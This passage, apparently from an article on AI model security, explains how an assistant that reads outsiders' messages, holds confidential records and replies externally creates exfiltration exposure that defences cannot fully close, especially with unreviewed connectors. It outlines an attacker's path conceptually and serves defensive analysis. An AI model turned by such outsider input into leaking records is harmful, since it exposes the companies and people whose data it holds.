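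Defences can therefore stop exposure from growing in a good deal of ordinary work. The manufacturer could connect its assistant to a dozen more internal systems and, with permissions granted for each task and no open exits, expose almost nothing more to a supplier. But defences don't stop the growth when an assistant answers outsiders from confidential records without supervision, which is the job companies seem to want most. That job needs a source (the outsiders' messages), a store (the records) and an exit (the replies) at the same time, and every added store increases what a successful attacker could take.

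Even where the defences work, someone has to extend them to each new connector by describing its output, deciding who may see its data and listing where it may connect. Pluto Security found that employees often install connectors without any review. The defences can't restrict a connector the security team doesn't know about.
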